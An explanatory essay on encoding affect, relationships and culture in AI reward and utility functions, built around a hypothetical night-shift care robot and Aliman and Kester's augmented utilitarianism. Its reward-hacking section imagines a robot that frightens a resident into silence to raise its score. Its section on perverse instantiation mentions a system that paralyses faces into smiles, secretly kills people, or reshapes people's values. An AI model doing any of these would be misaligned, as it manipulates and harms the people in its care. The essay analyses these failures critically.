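# Emotional and Social Information in the Goals Given to AI Systems

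## What goes into an AI system's objective

An objective function computes the number that an AI system's training or choice of actions is meant to raise or lower. It may count prediction errors, points in a game or clicks on an advertisement. Some researchers have proposed or built objective functions that also account for people's feelings, the relationship between two parties, and the culture in which people judge an act. Whether a single number can represent these things depends partly on how the function works.

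For example, a care robot might be on night duty in a nursing home when a resident is due a pill at two in the morning. She is asleep, and the robot can wake her or let her sleep until six.

### Loss, reward and utility functions

Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues (2023), in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning*, describe an objective function as a scalar (a single number) that measures an algorithm's performance. In machine learning it usually takes the form of a loss function, which training makes as small as possible. A loss compares a model's output with the right answer, example by example, and averages the gaps. For numerical predictions, *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) lists mean squared error as a natural choice:

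L = (1/N) Σ (tᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of examples, tᵢ is the true value and yᵢ is the prediction. Suppose part of the robot's software predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how upset a resident will be on waking. It predicts 3 and 7 for two residents, and the nurses record 5 and 6. The squared gaps are 4 and 1, so the loss is 2.5. This objective includes feelings, but only as something to predict. The loss doesn't penalize distress itself, so a correct forecast of great distress scores as well as a correct forecast of none.

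A reward function does attach good and bad to what happens. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error. After each step the function returns a number, and the agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the quantity to maximise, the return, as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

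G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so a robot that earns points for a quiet room would never wake anyone to take a tablet, because the harm of missing it comes later.

A utility function assigns a number to a state of affairs, higher numbers going to the ones that somebody prefers. The system estimates how likely each result is under each action and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

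EU(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) U(s′)

Reward and utility are closely related. Murphy treats reward maximisation as one instance of maximising expected utility. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, goes further and likens the reinforcement learner to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The comparison is loose, because a reward need not represent anyone's pleasure. Roff is more convincing on the narrower point that an instruction to maximise a number is empty until someone specifies what kind of value the number represents.

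### Scoring an outcome or a whole transition

In the usual notation s is the state before the agent acts, a is the action and s′ is the state that results. A function of the form R(s′) scores only the result. A function of the form R(s, a, s′) scores the whole transition, so that the starting point and the action can change the score. With invented numbers, three night visits might come out like this:

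| Before (s) | Action (a) | After (s′) | R(s′) | R(s, a, s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Speaks softly and waits | Tablet taken, asleep again | 10 | 10 |
| Asleep | Turns on the ceiling light and takes her arm | Tablet taken, asleep again | 10 | 2 |
| Asleep, after asking staff to let her sleep | Speaks softly and waits | Tablet taken, asleep again | 10 | −3 |

An intermediate form, R(s, a), averages the reward over an action's possible results. If speaking softly sends the resident back to sleep four times in five (score 10) and leaves her awake and upset once in five (score −5), then R(s, a) is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. This average is enough for an agent that maximises expected reward, but it doesn't show how often the resident is left awake and upset.

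In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) propose replacing the utility function of classical utilitarianism, U(s′), with Uₓ(s, a, s′), where x is the perceiver, the person whose moral judgment of the event the function models. Their framework, augmented utilitarianism, makes utility depend on the perceiver, agent, action and outcome. The resident and the daughter who reads the night log may therefore assign different utilities to the same visit. A companion paper, *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), cites research on "procedural utility", the value people place on how a result came about.

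With R(s′), a designer can still make the score reflect the robot's action by adding "the robot took her arm" to the description of the resulting state. Murphy notes that one can always include the past in the present state by enlarging that state. R(s′) and R(s, a, s′) therefore differ less in what they could express in principle than in what they express with a given description of the world. The longer form is also not enough by itself, because it cannot reflect fear if the robot's record of a room holds only "tablet taken" and "asleep".

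### Affect, dyads and culture

Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at a moment (valence) and how activated or calm (arousal). An emotion is a named state, such as anger or pride. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, place fear at high arousal and negative valence. Two numbers are convenient for an objective function, but they lose distinctions. Moerland and colleagues report a common criticism that models based on such dimensions have difficulty separating anger from disgust. A robot may register that a resident is agitated and unhappy without any indication of whether she is frightened and needs reassurance, or angry and wants the robot out of her room. Named emotions keep such differences, but somebody has to choose which emotions to list. Psychologists' lists of basic emotions run from 2 entries to 18, by Moerland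 and colleagues' count. Most of their survey concerns emotion-like variables inside the agent, whereas this section concerns the affect of people.

Dyadic information concerns a pair, and the word "dyadic" is used in two different ways. One is for the moral dyad, which comes from a theory by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray that Aliman and Kester draw on. This dyad consists of an intentional agent and a vulnerable "patient", the one the agent harms. The more clearly someone sees such a pair in an event, the more immoral the event seems to them. An objective function needs facts about intention, vulnerability and damage to represent this dyad.

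The conversational dyad is the pair of a person seeking support and the person or system giving it. If the resident wakes and talks about her late husband, she and the robot form a conversational dyad, and the relevant facts are what she has disclosed, how the reply relates to it, and how she feels some turns later. The same two parties can form both dyads at once. For example, the robot might comfort her warmly and at length so that she will swallow a sedative she has refused. That exchange could score high as supportive conversation even though a moral judge would condemn it.

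Socio-cultural information covers the group, the norms and the place in which people perform and judge an act. A Muslim resident who keeps the Ramadan fast may want the robot to wake her before dawn so that she can eat, although the same action would disturb her neighbour. Measurements of her sleep would not reveal her preference, so the robot needs the date, her religion and her wishes.

### Three ways in

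Designers can write the information in as a parameter. For the night visit they might use

R = 10 × (tablet taken) − 2 × (expected distress) − 15 × (visit against her stated wish)

People can inspect the formula, and a family member could dispute the 15. But someone has to pick that number, and people have little practice at it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes a remark on how hard it is to put a dollar figure even on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Aliman and Kester's 2019 proposal relies on written parameters, as does their scheme for adding up the preferences of a whole society. Some of the parameters come from the theory of the moral dyad.

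The reward can also include emotional information that a sensor reads from a person, such as a resident's heart rate from a wristband or her expression as classified by a camera. The designers then don't need a theory of what upsets her, but they depend on an outward sign and on a device that reads it correctly. Systems that use facial expressions as reward work this way, and the unequal error rates of emotion recognition are especially a problem for this approach.

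The remaining way is to train a model to judge. For example, nurses watch pairs of recorded visits and mark the better one. A reward model, which scores another system's outputs, learns from these judgments to score visits that no nurse has watched. Training the reward model requires its own loss function, so one objective is nested inside another. A learned judge can also consider more than a single moment. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a scoring model for the video game Minecraft, whose inputs are the last several frames of play and a goal in plain words, because one frame seldom shows whether the player has met a goal like shearing a sheep. Similarly, a single moment seldom shows whether a system has met the goal "Reassure the resident." This approach also includes training a chatbot on a simulated user's emotion scores and using rewards for both sides of a supportive conversation. It raises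 most directly the question of whose speech and values a reward model favours.

Chatbots trained for warmth are harder to classify. Emotional information enters their objective through example replies, which a loss function compares with the model's own.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The home wants a resident to be well, rested and treated with respect, but the robot's reward contains a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A sensor reading is one example. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), either designers craft proxies by hand or the proxies come from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

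Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the robot earns points when the tablet is gone and the room stays quiet. During trial and error, it tells a resident that the doctor will be cross if she makes a noise. Frightened, she takes the tablet and lies still, and the score goes up. Training strengthens policies that produce this result.

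Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. They also show that leaving terms out of the true reward does not usually yield an unhackable proxy. A proxy can therefore be hackable whether its designer drops the resident's feelings because they are hard to measure or includes a crude measure of them.

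The theorem covers every possible policy, so it does not show how much harm a given proxy does in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more usable test, which defines hacking by comparison with a base policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and a policy hacks the proxy when it does worse on that measure than typical human driving. For the robot, the natural base policy is what an ordinary night nurse would do.

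Including people's feelings in an objective is complicated because the AI system can alter those feelings. If a care robot's reward depends on a resident's mood, it can increase that reward by caring for her well or by making her easier to please.

### Discrimination, and two questions for every case

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats a social group systematically worse, whether or not anyone intended it. It is direct when the system uses the group trait itself, for instance if the robot's reward gives less weight to the distress of residents over 85. It can also work through a proxy, which here means a variable that stands in for a protected trait. Suppose the reward includes a small penalty for time spent in corridors, and the home houses its publicly funded residents, many of them immigrants, in the far wing. Visits there incur a larger penalty, so the robot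 makes fewer of them, even though its software doesn't record anyone's origin.

Deleting sensitive entries may therefore not solve the problem. Without the entry for religion, the robot cannot favour or neglect Muslims directly, but it also cannot wake a fasting resident for her meal, and the far wing still gets fewer visits. Including information about relationships also has both benefits and risks. Roff observes that a utility function that counts everyone's interests impartially cannot account for special duties, such as those of parents to their children, but that impartiality tends to guard against preferences that would undermine other people's rights or well-being.

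Equal treatment is awkward to express as a reward. Abel and colleagues proved that for some sets of acceptable behaviours, no reward function of the form R(s, a, s′), or of the simpler forms, makes exactly those behaviours best. In one of their examples, an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. Similar reasoning applies when a robot visits two residents with the same prescription, one after the other. The home will accept waking both or letting both sleep, but not waking only one. Suppose that both equal policies reach the top score, M. The score for a night is the sum of the scores for the two rooms, so the two uneven policies, which combine the same four room scores differently, must also total 2M. Neither can exceed M, so each equals M, and uneven treatment scores as well as equal treatment. The difficulty goes away if the state in the second room includes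 a record of what the robot did in the first, because the reward can then depend on how both residents were treated.

Two questions apply to every case. The first is whether the objective function can encode emotional and social information at all, so that a higher score corresponds to what people feel and judge and not merely to a sign of it. The second is whether encoding this information makes the system treat different groups more or less fairly. Answering the second question requires comparing the system with and without the information, and breaking down its errors and scores by group.

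## The 2019 argument for putting affect into utility functions

In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester use the term "ethical goal function" for a utility function that a society, or a group representing it, writes for an AI system. They argue that such a function may clash with people's moral judgments if it contains nothing about affect. The argument draws on cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), computer security and neuroscience. The paper is theoretical and leaves the first experimental studies to future work.

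### The good regulator theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove and used as the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Aliman and Kester infer that a utility function must be a model of people's ethical intuitions if it is to respect them. They propose building on the models of moral judgment that psychology and neuroscience already offer.

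The theorem is narrower than its title. A regulator R responds to events in a system S, and the two together produce an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum entropy follows a fixed rule, h: S → R, with one response for each event.

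A heating controller in the nursing home shows how the proof works. Suppose that on cold nights it sometimes picks a setting that brings the bedrooms to 21 degrees and sometimes one that brings them to 18. The outcomes would be less spread out if it chose whichever temperature is already more common overall more often, so this controller is not optimal. An optimal controller produces a single temperature on cold nights. If several settings produce that temperature, a designer can remove all but one without losing anything. The controller then follows a rule that leads from the weather to a setting, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model. They concede that other optimal regulators may not be models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex.

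Most people mean more than this by a model. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the 1970 claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables from information about them. On his reading, the proof shows only that a noise-free optimal regulator is equivalent to one that does this reconstruction. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader imagined streets that tend to fill with rubbish and a regulator whose efforts to clean them only sometimes work. The regulator gets the most predictable outcome by doing nothing, so it counts as good. Wentworth replied that one can define Z so that lowering its entropy raises expected utility, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't work with that construction. Another reader defended Conant and Ashby, saying they had never equated low entropy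 with high utility.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement for the original theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which the agent and its environment together stay inside a chosen "good set" indefinitely. An observer can always interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. But these beliefs depend on the observer's interpretation as well as on the agent, and they may be trivial.

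Neither theorem supports Aliman and Kester's argument, because an ethical goal function corresponds to the standard for judging a regulator, not to the regulator itself. That standard is low entropy in the 1970 paper and the good set in the 2025 paper. Both proofs take it as given, so they can't determine what it should contain. The argument loses little without the theorems, because its conclusion is trivially true, as Aliman and Kester acknowledge. A function that agrees with people's moral judgments has to reproduce the distinctions those judgments depend on.

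### Requisite variety and the adversary

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs enough different responses to cope with the different disturbances it faces. For example, a robot that stocks three different doses cannot correctly treat residents who between them need five.

Aliman and Kester apply the law to utility functions by imagining an attacker who knows both the function and how people judge events. The attacker looks for an event that people condemn but the function scores highly, or for a set of events that the function ranks in an order most people would find unethical. Aliman and Kester call these "ethical adversarial examples", by analogy with slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. Since the function can't change how varied human morality is, its designers can only make the function more varied, by encoding more of what people respond to.

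The core of this step is sound even without cybernetics. Suppose the resident's daughter would score the gentle night visit 10 and the rough one 2, while the function receives only "tablet taken" and "asleep" for both. It must give both visits the same score, so its score will differ from hers by at least 4 points for at least one visit. Fixing this requires another input that distinguishes the visits, because no tuning can make the function score identical inputs differently.

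Adding an input doesn't guarantee a better utility function, though. Suppose the designers add the resident's distress, which is 0 on the gentle visit and 4 on the rough one. If they subtract 2 points per unit of distress, the visits score 10 and 2, matching the daughter's judgment. If they subtract 6, the rough visit scores −14. This is 16 points too low, twice the error of a function that ignored distress and gave both visits a 10. If a missed tablet scores 0, the robot would also withhold an urgent heart tablet that it could deliver only by waking the resident roughly, although her daughter would want her to have it. The law of requisite variety sets a minimum number of distinctions but doesn't determine how much each should count.

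The utility function also doesn't need to include every distinction. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's repaired theorem pointed out that a system need not keep information that never changes which action is best. For example, if winter makes the daughter feel worse about every night visit by the same amount, the function can omit the season.

Each new input also gives the attacker another thing to manipulate. If measured distress lowers the score, someone can keep the robot away from a resident by feigning distress, and a sedative that flattens a resident's expression will raise it. Aliman and Kester accept that an attacker may still deceive a system's perception, however rich its utility function is.

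### Affect in every judgment

The claim that the inputs must include affect comes from neuroscience, chiefly the work of Lisa Feldman Barrett. She argues that the brain's central task is allostasis, or anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them. In her constructionist view, the brain builds every mental state, including anger and moral judgments that feel unemotional, from sensations inside the body, sensations from the outside world, and past experience. People experience the sensations from inside the body as core affect. Barrett rejects the popular picture of a rational outer layer of the brain struggling with an emotional layer beneath it.

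Aliman and Kester quote Barrett's conclusion that "no decision or action can be free of interoception and affect", where interoception is the sensing of the body's interior. They add that no particular emotion is necessary for a moral judgment. A designer would therefore need to include valence and arousal in a utility function, but not a list of named emotions. Aliman and Kester conclude cautiously that a utility function without affect-related parameters "might" lack sufficient variety.

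The caution is warranted, because something can be part of every judgment without explaining why judgments differ. People need oxygen to make judgments, for example, but nobody proposes including it in a utility function. Leaving out affect does harm only if affect changes people's judgments in ways that the function's other inputs don't capture. Whether and how often this happens is an empirical question that the neuroscience of allostasis doesn't settle.

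Barrett's claim concerns the affect of the person who judges, such as the daughter who feels uneasy as she reads the night log. The resident's distress, by contrast, is part of the event being judged. A designer may have good moral reasons to subtract points for that distress, but Barrett's account of the judging brain does not provide one.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) had already linked values to affect in a different way. Sotala wanted a definition of human values that an AI system could use to learn them, and he found the economists' notion of preference inadequate because it describes what people choose but not why. For example, in the "Less Is More" test, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. A model that infers preferences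 from choices would assign them a preference for fewer treats.

Sotala's alternative uses the value function from reinforcement learning, which rates a state by the rewards an agent can expect from there on. He suggests that human values are concepts that group situations which brought rewards in the past, and that the brain stores part of their value as the good or bad feeling attached to each concept. This feeling depends on context. For example, rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but want and like it when deprived of salt. A system that learns values would map a person's sources of reward and the affect attached to her concepts, then use the map to rank outcomes.

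People can want things they don't like, as in compulsions. Sotala builds on liking rather than wanting because it seems closer to what people care about, and he calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. He also admits that his framework is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions, and that it would not have predicted the known finding that less emotional people tend to give more "utilitarian" answers to moral dilemmas. This finding is compatible with Barrett's view that affect is never absent, but it suggests that affect counts for more in some people's judgments than in others'. A designer who adds an affect parameter would therefore still need to find out how much affect counts for each person.

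### The formula, term by term

Aliman and Kester express the dependence on a perceiver in one equation:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The daughter reading the log can serve as the perceiver x.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a, s′) | The event: starting state, action, resulting state | Her mother was asleep; the robot took her arm; the tablet is gone |
| Bₓ | Sensations from the perceiver's own body, which she notices as core affect | She is tired and tense |
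| Pₓ | The perceiver's prior experience | She remembers her mother's fear of being handled after a fall |
| Eₓ | Sensory information from the perceiver's surroundings | She is reading in a noisy corridor |
| mₓ | The function that combines all of these into a mental state | Alarm at what she reads |
| vₓ | The transformation of that mental state into a number | −4 |

Aliman and Kester simplify by treating a person's body, memory and surroundings as constant while she assigns her utilities. Moral judgments change over time, so strictly the function also needs a time argument t. They suggest that regular updates could take its place, much as a democracy holds regular elections.

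The paper describes the equation's vₓ only as some scientifically determined transformation that the perceiver chooses, and it gives no method for computing mₓ. Some choice of mₓ and vₓ can therefore reproduce any list of ratings that the daughter might produce, so the equation makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. It serves instead as a list of things a moral rating may depend on.

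One entry on that list, how well the daughter slept, is awkward. After a good night's sleep, she might have given the same visit a 1. Under the equation, both numbers are her utility, each for a different Bₓ, and there is no basis for preferring the rested judgment to the tired one. A designer could average her ratings from several days, but that would treat part of the affect as noise, whereas the argument so far has treated affect as part of what morality is.

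The numbers would come from people who watch a film of a possible future event, or experience it in virtual reality, and then rate it. Aliman and Kester concede that this wouldn't scale. For practical use, they replace the equation with a weighted sum of measurable parameters, added up over all members of society.

Aliman and Kester also maintain that designers of ethical utility functions for advanced systems in critical fields must use the longer form, because U(s′) might create safety risks. This is too strong, because a designer can expand the description of the outcome to include the starting state and the action, as with R(s′). Philosophers call a related manoeuvre "consequentialising", which means rewriting a theory that evaluates acts or motives as a theory about outcomes, by counting facts about the act as part of the outcome. Aliman and Kester say in their companion paper that augmented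 utilitarianism is not an attempt to do this, but anyone who wants to keep U(s′) can still do it. Including s and a is therefore convenient but adds no expressive power. The subscript x adds more, because it requires the designer to state whose judgment the number represents.

Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, restate the framework more modestly. They ask which units a moral model should use, and compare this to how an infant must find the boundaries between words in a stream of speech. They want the smallest set of elements with which a designer could express any ethical framework a society might choose, and they arrive at four: perceiver, agent, action and patient. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent, deontology on the action, and utilitarianism on the consequences for the patient. Care ethics is one of their examples of a view that includes the perceiver. The 2019 equation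 had no separate term for the patient, who appeared only as part of s and s′.

In this version, designers can choose whether to set parameters for each element. The chapter also cites evidence that moral judgments depend on the perceiver and the agent. People tend to judge a moral event with more distance when they read about it in a second language, and they rated crashes of self-driving cars as more severe than similar crashes with human drivers, whatever the cause. Because the damage was similar, a score based only on outcomes would miss the difference in how people rated the crashes. The result does not settle whether an objective function should reproduce that difference.

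### "Make us smile"

Perverse instantiation occurs when a system achieves the goal it was given in a way that its makers would abhor. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI system with the goal "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant smiles. In a companion paper, Aliman and Kester attribute such cases to two faults.

One problem is that a smile is a poor criterion for well-being. Even happiness is only part of what psychologists mean by the term. The PERMA measure has five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. People with paralysed faces would be unlikely to score well on all five.

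The other fault can remain even when the criterion is good. Given the goal "Make all people flourish", a system might kill everyone, or secretly reduce the population until the few uninformed people who are left all flourish. Aliman and Kester blame what they call the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment, in which the people who write the function score future states as if they were remote observers and leave out how the plan affects them now. When these people call the result "perverse", they express the reaction they left out. Aliman and Kester propose having present people simulate the whole course of events and score that, so that their horror at a secret genocide lowers its utility.

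Some of these cases have a simpler explanation. Killing everyone satisfies "all people flourish" only because any statement about all members of an empty group is true. A function that adds up well-being would score an empty world at 0, far below the present one. The secret genocide succeeds if the function averages well-being, because a million people at 9 out of 10 have a higher average than eight billion at 6, but it fails badly if the function uses the sum. Both functions depend only on the outcome, so changing the arithmetic is enough to exclude these two plans.

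The remedy also protects people only from plans that somebody has simulated. Perverse instantiation is dangerous mainly because the designers did not foresee the plan, and Aliman and Kester acknowledge that nobody can elicit utilities for all possible future scenarios. For plans nobody has simulated, the system would need a model that predicts how people would react, and a wrong prediction could lead it to accept a terrible plan.

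A system that scores well when people approve of a scenario could also raise its score by changing the people. To prevent this, Sotala proposed evaluating the system's own actions by the person's existing values. If her present values would not approve of the system rewriting her brain, it may not do so, however content she would be afterwards. The system must therefore already know those values and recognise the milder kinds of influence to which a person might also object.

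### Present intuitions and present prejudice

A faithful model of people's moral intuitions includes their prejudices. Suppose the daughter resents the robot spending time with the immigrant resident next door. Her memories and feelings are inputs to Uₓ, so the function gives those visits a lower utility, and a more accurate model reproduces her resentment more exactly. The 2022 chapter describes how "affective realism" makes this worse. Feelings are so interwoven with perception that people tend to see what they believe, so the daughter may sincerely report that the robot neglects her mother even if it doesn't.

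Sotala takes a starker example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In Orissa, India, purity rules divide temples into zones. Foreigners and dogs may stay near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with such rules come to find the associated ideas self-evident. A system that recorded the affect attached to each of their concepts could also record the low standing of foreigners.

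Aliman and Kester offer some help with prejudice. They expect societies to revise their goal functions regularly, and they think immersive simulations may encourage some forms of empathy. However, the "debiasing" in their framework is meant mainly to correct people's poor forecasts of how they will feel about future events, rather than prejudice. Augmented utilitarianism is descriptive by design, so it gives no ground for overruling a prejudice that most perceivers share. *Requisite Variety* allows legal rules to constrain the utility function from outside. In the nursing home, a ban on discrimination would then protect the immigrant resident, even though the affect parameters might well work against her.

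The patient's affect is more promising in this respect. A function that includes each resident's distress can reflect rougher handling of people in the far wing. The designers still have to weight everyone's distress equally and measure it equally well.

Aliman and Kester also discuss reducing the variety of moral judgments. They reason that if everyone enjoyed a high level of well-being, people's experiences and surroundings would become more alike, and their moral intuitions might converge. They present this as a conceivable long-term development and offer no data for it. Convergence also isn't obviously desirable. The resident who fasts during Ramadan and her neighbour who wants to sleep can both be doing well while disagreeing about when the robot should wake them.

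### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Aliman and Kester claim that another advantage of utilities that depend on mental states is that they avoid a set of impossibility theorems in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. The companion paper describes a population A of about 10 billion people with very high welfare and a population Z of about 10,000 billion whose lives are barely acceptable. If each person in A has a welfare of 100 and each person in Z a welfare of 1, the totals are 1,000 billion and 10,000 billion, so a function that adds up welfare ranks Z higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

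The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that changing the arithmetic again doesn't solve the problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a version of his result in which no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions: Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority, Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. Each condition sounds modest. Egalitarian Dominance prefers an equal population to another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. Weak Non-Sadism requires, roughly, that adding enough people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones. The proof shows that the five conditions together imply a cycle, in which each population must be better than the next and the last better than the first.

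In 2018 Peter Eckersley argued that this makes such utility functions a safety risk, because a system that maximises one is bound to violate some strong intuition. He proposed building moral uncertainty into the system, using either a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a probability distribution over several complete rankings.

Aliman and Kester, in *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019), accept that the theorems are sound but deny that they prevent ethical goal functions. They drop the assumption that the ranking of populations depends only on how many people live and how well. In their framework, it also depends on who is judging and which world they live in. People in a world like A find it repugnant to choose Z, while people already in a world like Z might find it repugnant to choose A, because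 the route from their world to A could involve a genocide. These judgments don't contradict each other because they concern different transitions.

This dissolves conflicts between perceivers in different worlds. It does not help a single perceiver whose own judgments run in a circle. Suppose the daughter, comparing three policies from where she stands today, thinks the first better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. Her utility function would need

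u₁ > u₂ > u₃ > u₁

and no three numbers can satisfy this. The function has to overrule her somewhere. She could escape if a policy's score were allowed to vary with the alternative she had in mind, but the formula has no term for alternatives, and Aliman and Kester hold Bₓ, Pₓ and Eₓ constant while she assigns utilities. The 2022 chapter locates the escape in functions over "time integrals", which cover a stretch of time instead of a snapshot. These functions still assign one number to each option, so the same difficulty arises.

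Adding the individual functions together also brings back a single ranking, because the sum gives each available policy one number. A system that maximises the sum therefore has a complete ranking of those policies, including ones that affect how many people will live. Arrhenius's theorem does not strictly cover this ranking, which depends on the present world and the feelings of present people. But his conditions can be restated as conditions on choices from a given starting point, and the same conflict then follows if enough policies are available. The companion paper itself notes that the impossibility result extends to non-consequentialist frameworks such as deontological ethics, so scoring actions instead of outcomes is not enough to avoid it.

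Aliman and Kester could answer that their function only describes what people want and was never meant to satisfy Arrhenius's conditions. That answer is consistent, but they would have to accept that the sum will break at least one condition, and that which one depends on the weights people happen to choose. Eckersley's proposal handles this better, because a system with a partial order can leave a contested choice open. Similarly, Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, identifies vagueness about value as a promising way to escape or at least soften the theorems.

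Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every way of ranking populations leads to some instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, so it cannot help anyone choose between rankings. If they are right, U(s′) need not be replaced with Uₓ(s, a, s′) just because it can lead to a repugnant conclusion.

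## A goal function added up from everyone's preferences

Aliman and Kester propose to build their weighted sum of measurable parameters for one field of use at a time, in four steps:

1. People agree on a validation measure, which will later show whether the function works. One suggestion is how satisfied society is with the AI systems in that field over time.
2. They agree on a list of relevant parameters that scientists can measure. The list may include affective, dyadic, cultural, social, political and legal information.
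3. Each person chooses parameters from the list and gives them weights, according to what she thinks matters for well-being in that field.
4. Adding up these personal functions gives the goal function for the whole society.

Aliman and Kester compare this to an election in which each person divides one vote among several parameters. People can disagree about how much a resident's calm matters, as long as they agree on the list of parameters, how to add up the votes, and the validation measure.

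### Ten people, two actions

The aggregate formula is

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here n indexes the people and i indexes the clusters. A cluster Cᵢ is a single parameter or a group of correlated parameters. The preference function fᵢⁿ turns the cluster's value into a score for person n. It may be a straight line or a curve. On a curve, for example, the first improvement in calm may add more to the score than the last. The weight wᵢⁿ is the share of person n's vote that goes to the cluster, and each person's weights sum to 1.

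Suppose the care robot can make its night round in two ways. Action A, a fast round, scores 0.9 on staff time saved and 0.2 on the calm of one anxious resident. Action B, a slower round, scores 0.5 on staff time saved and 0.8 on calm. Nine people give staff time a weight of 0.8 and calm a weight of 0.2, while a tenth gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. All preference functions are linear, so each of the nine scores A at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

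| | Weights (time, calm) | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine people | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Tenth person | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Total for all ten | | 7.11 | 5.81 |

The robot chooses A, even though the function includes affect and everyone gave it some weight. Including a feeling in the function only ensures that people can trade it off against other things. The tenth person may even be the anxious resident herself, but her measured distress and her one vote in ten together don't change the result.

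Unlike a majority vote, the sum takes into account how strongly each person's weights favour an action. The nine prefer A by 0.20 each, and the tenth prefers B by 0.50. If three of the ten had her weights, B would win by 6.23 to 6.13. But people can gain by exaggerating their preferences. One of the other seven could claim to care only about staff time, with weights of 1 and 0, and A would win again by 6.27 to 6.17.

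Adding up linear preference functions also loses the differences between individuals. The average weights in the original group are 0.73 for time and 0.27 for calm, and the totals are exactly ten times the scores of one imaginary person with those weights. Ten people who all held this moderate view would therefore produce the same totals as the divided group.

Curved preference functions preserve more of the differences between people, but the formula doesn't limit the scores they can produce. If the tenth person can choose a function that gives a calm of 0.2 a score of −10, she has a veto, and so does anyone else who does the same. If all scores must lie between 0 and 1, she can favour B by at most 1 point. The other nine together favour A by 1.8 points, so she loses whatever weights and curves she chooses.

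Aliman and Kester's best answer is that they allow legal constraints on the function. A rule that no action may leave a resident's calm below 0.3 would exclude A before anyone added up the scores. Another remedy would be to maximise the score of the worst-off group instead of the sum.

### The moral dyad as an interaction

A sum also has trouble with the moral dyad, because how bad an intention seems depends on the harm it does and on who suffers it. Suppose the resident's daughter rates four events in which a carer grips her mother's arm:

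| | No bruise | Bruise |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | 0 | −1 |
| Intending to hurt her | −2 | −8 |

The intention lowers the score by 2 points when there is no bruise and by 7 when there is one. If intention and damage are in separate clusters, the score has the form g(intention) + h(damage), so the intention must lower it by the same amount in both cases. Adding the penalty of 2 for the intention alone to the penalty of 1 for the bruise alone then gives −3 for the event with both, not −8. Making g or h nonlinear doesn't help, and neither does adding more people's preferences, since a sum of such functions has the same form.

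Giving vulnerability its own cluster with a negative score creates another problem, because every event involving a frail resident then loses points, even a harmless visit. A robot deciding whom to visit next would score better by choosing sturdier residents, and so would neglect the frail people the parameter was meant to protect.

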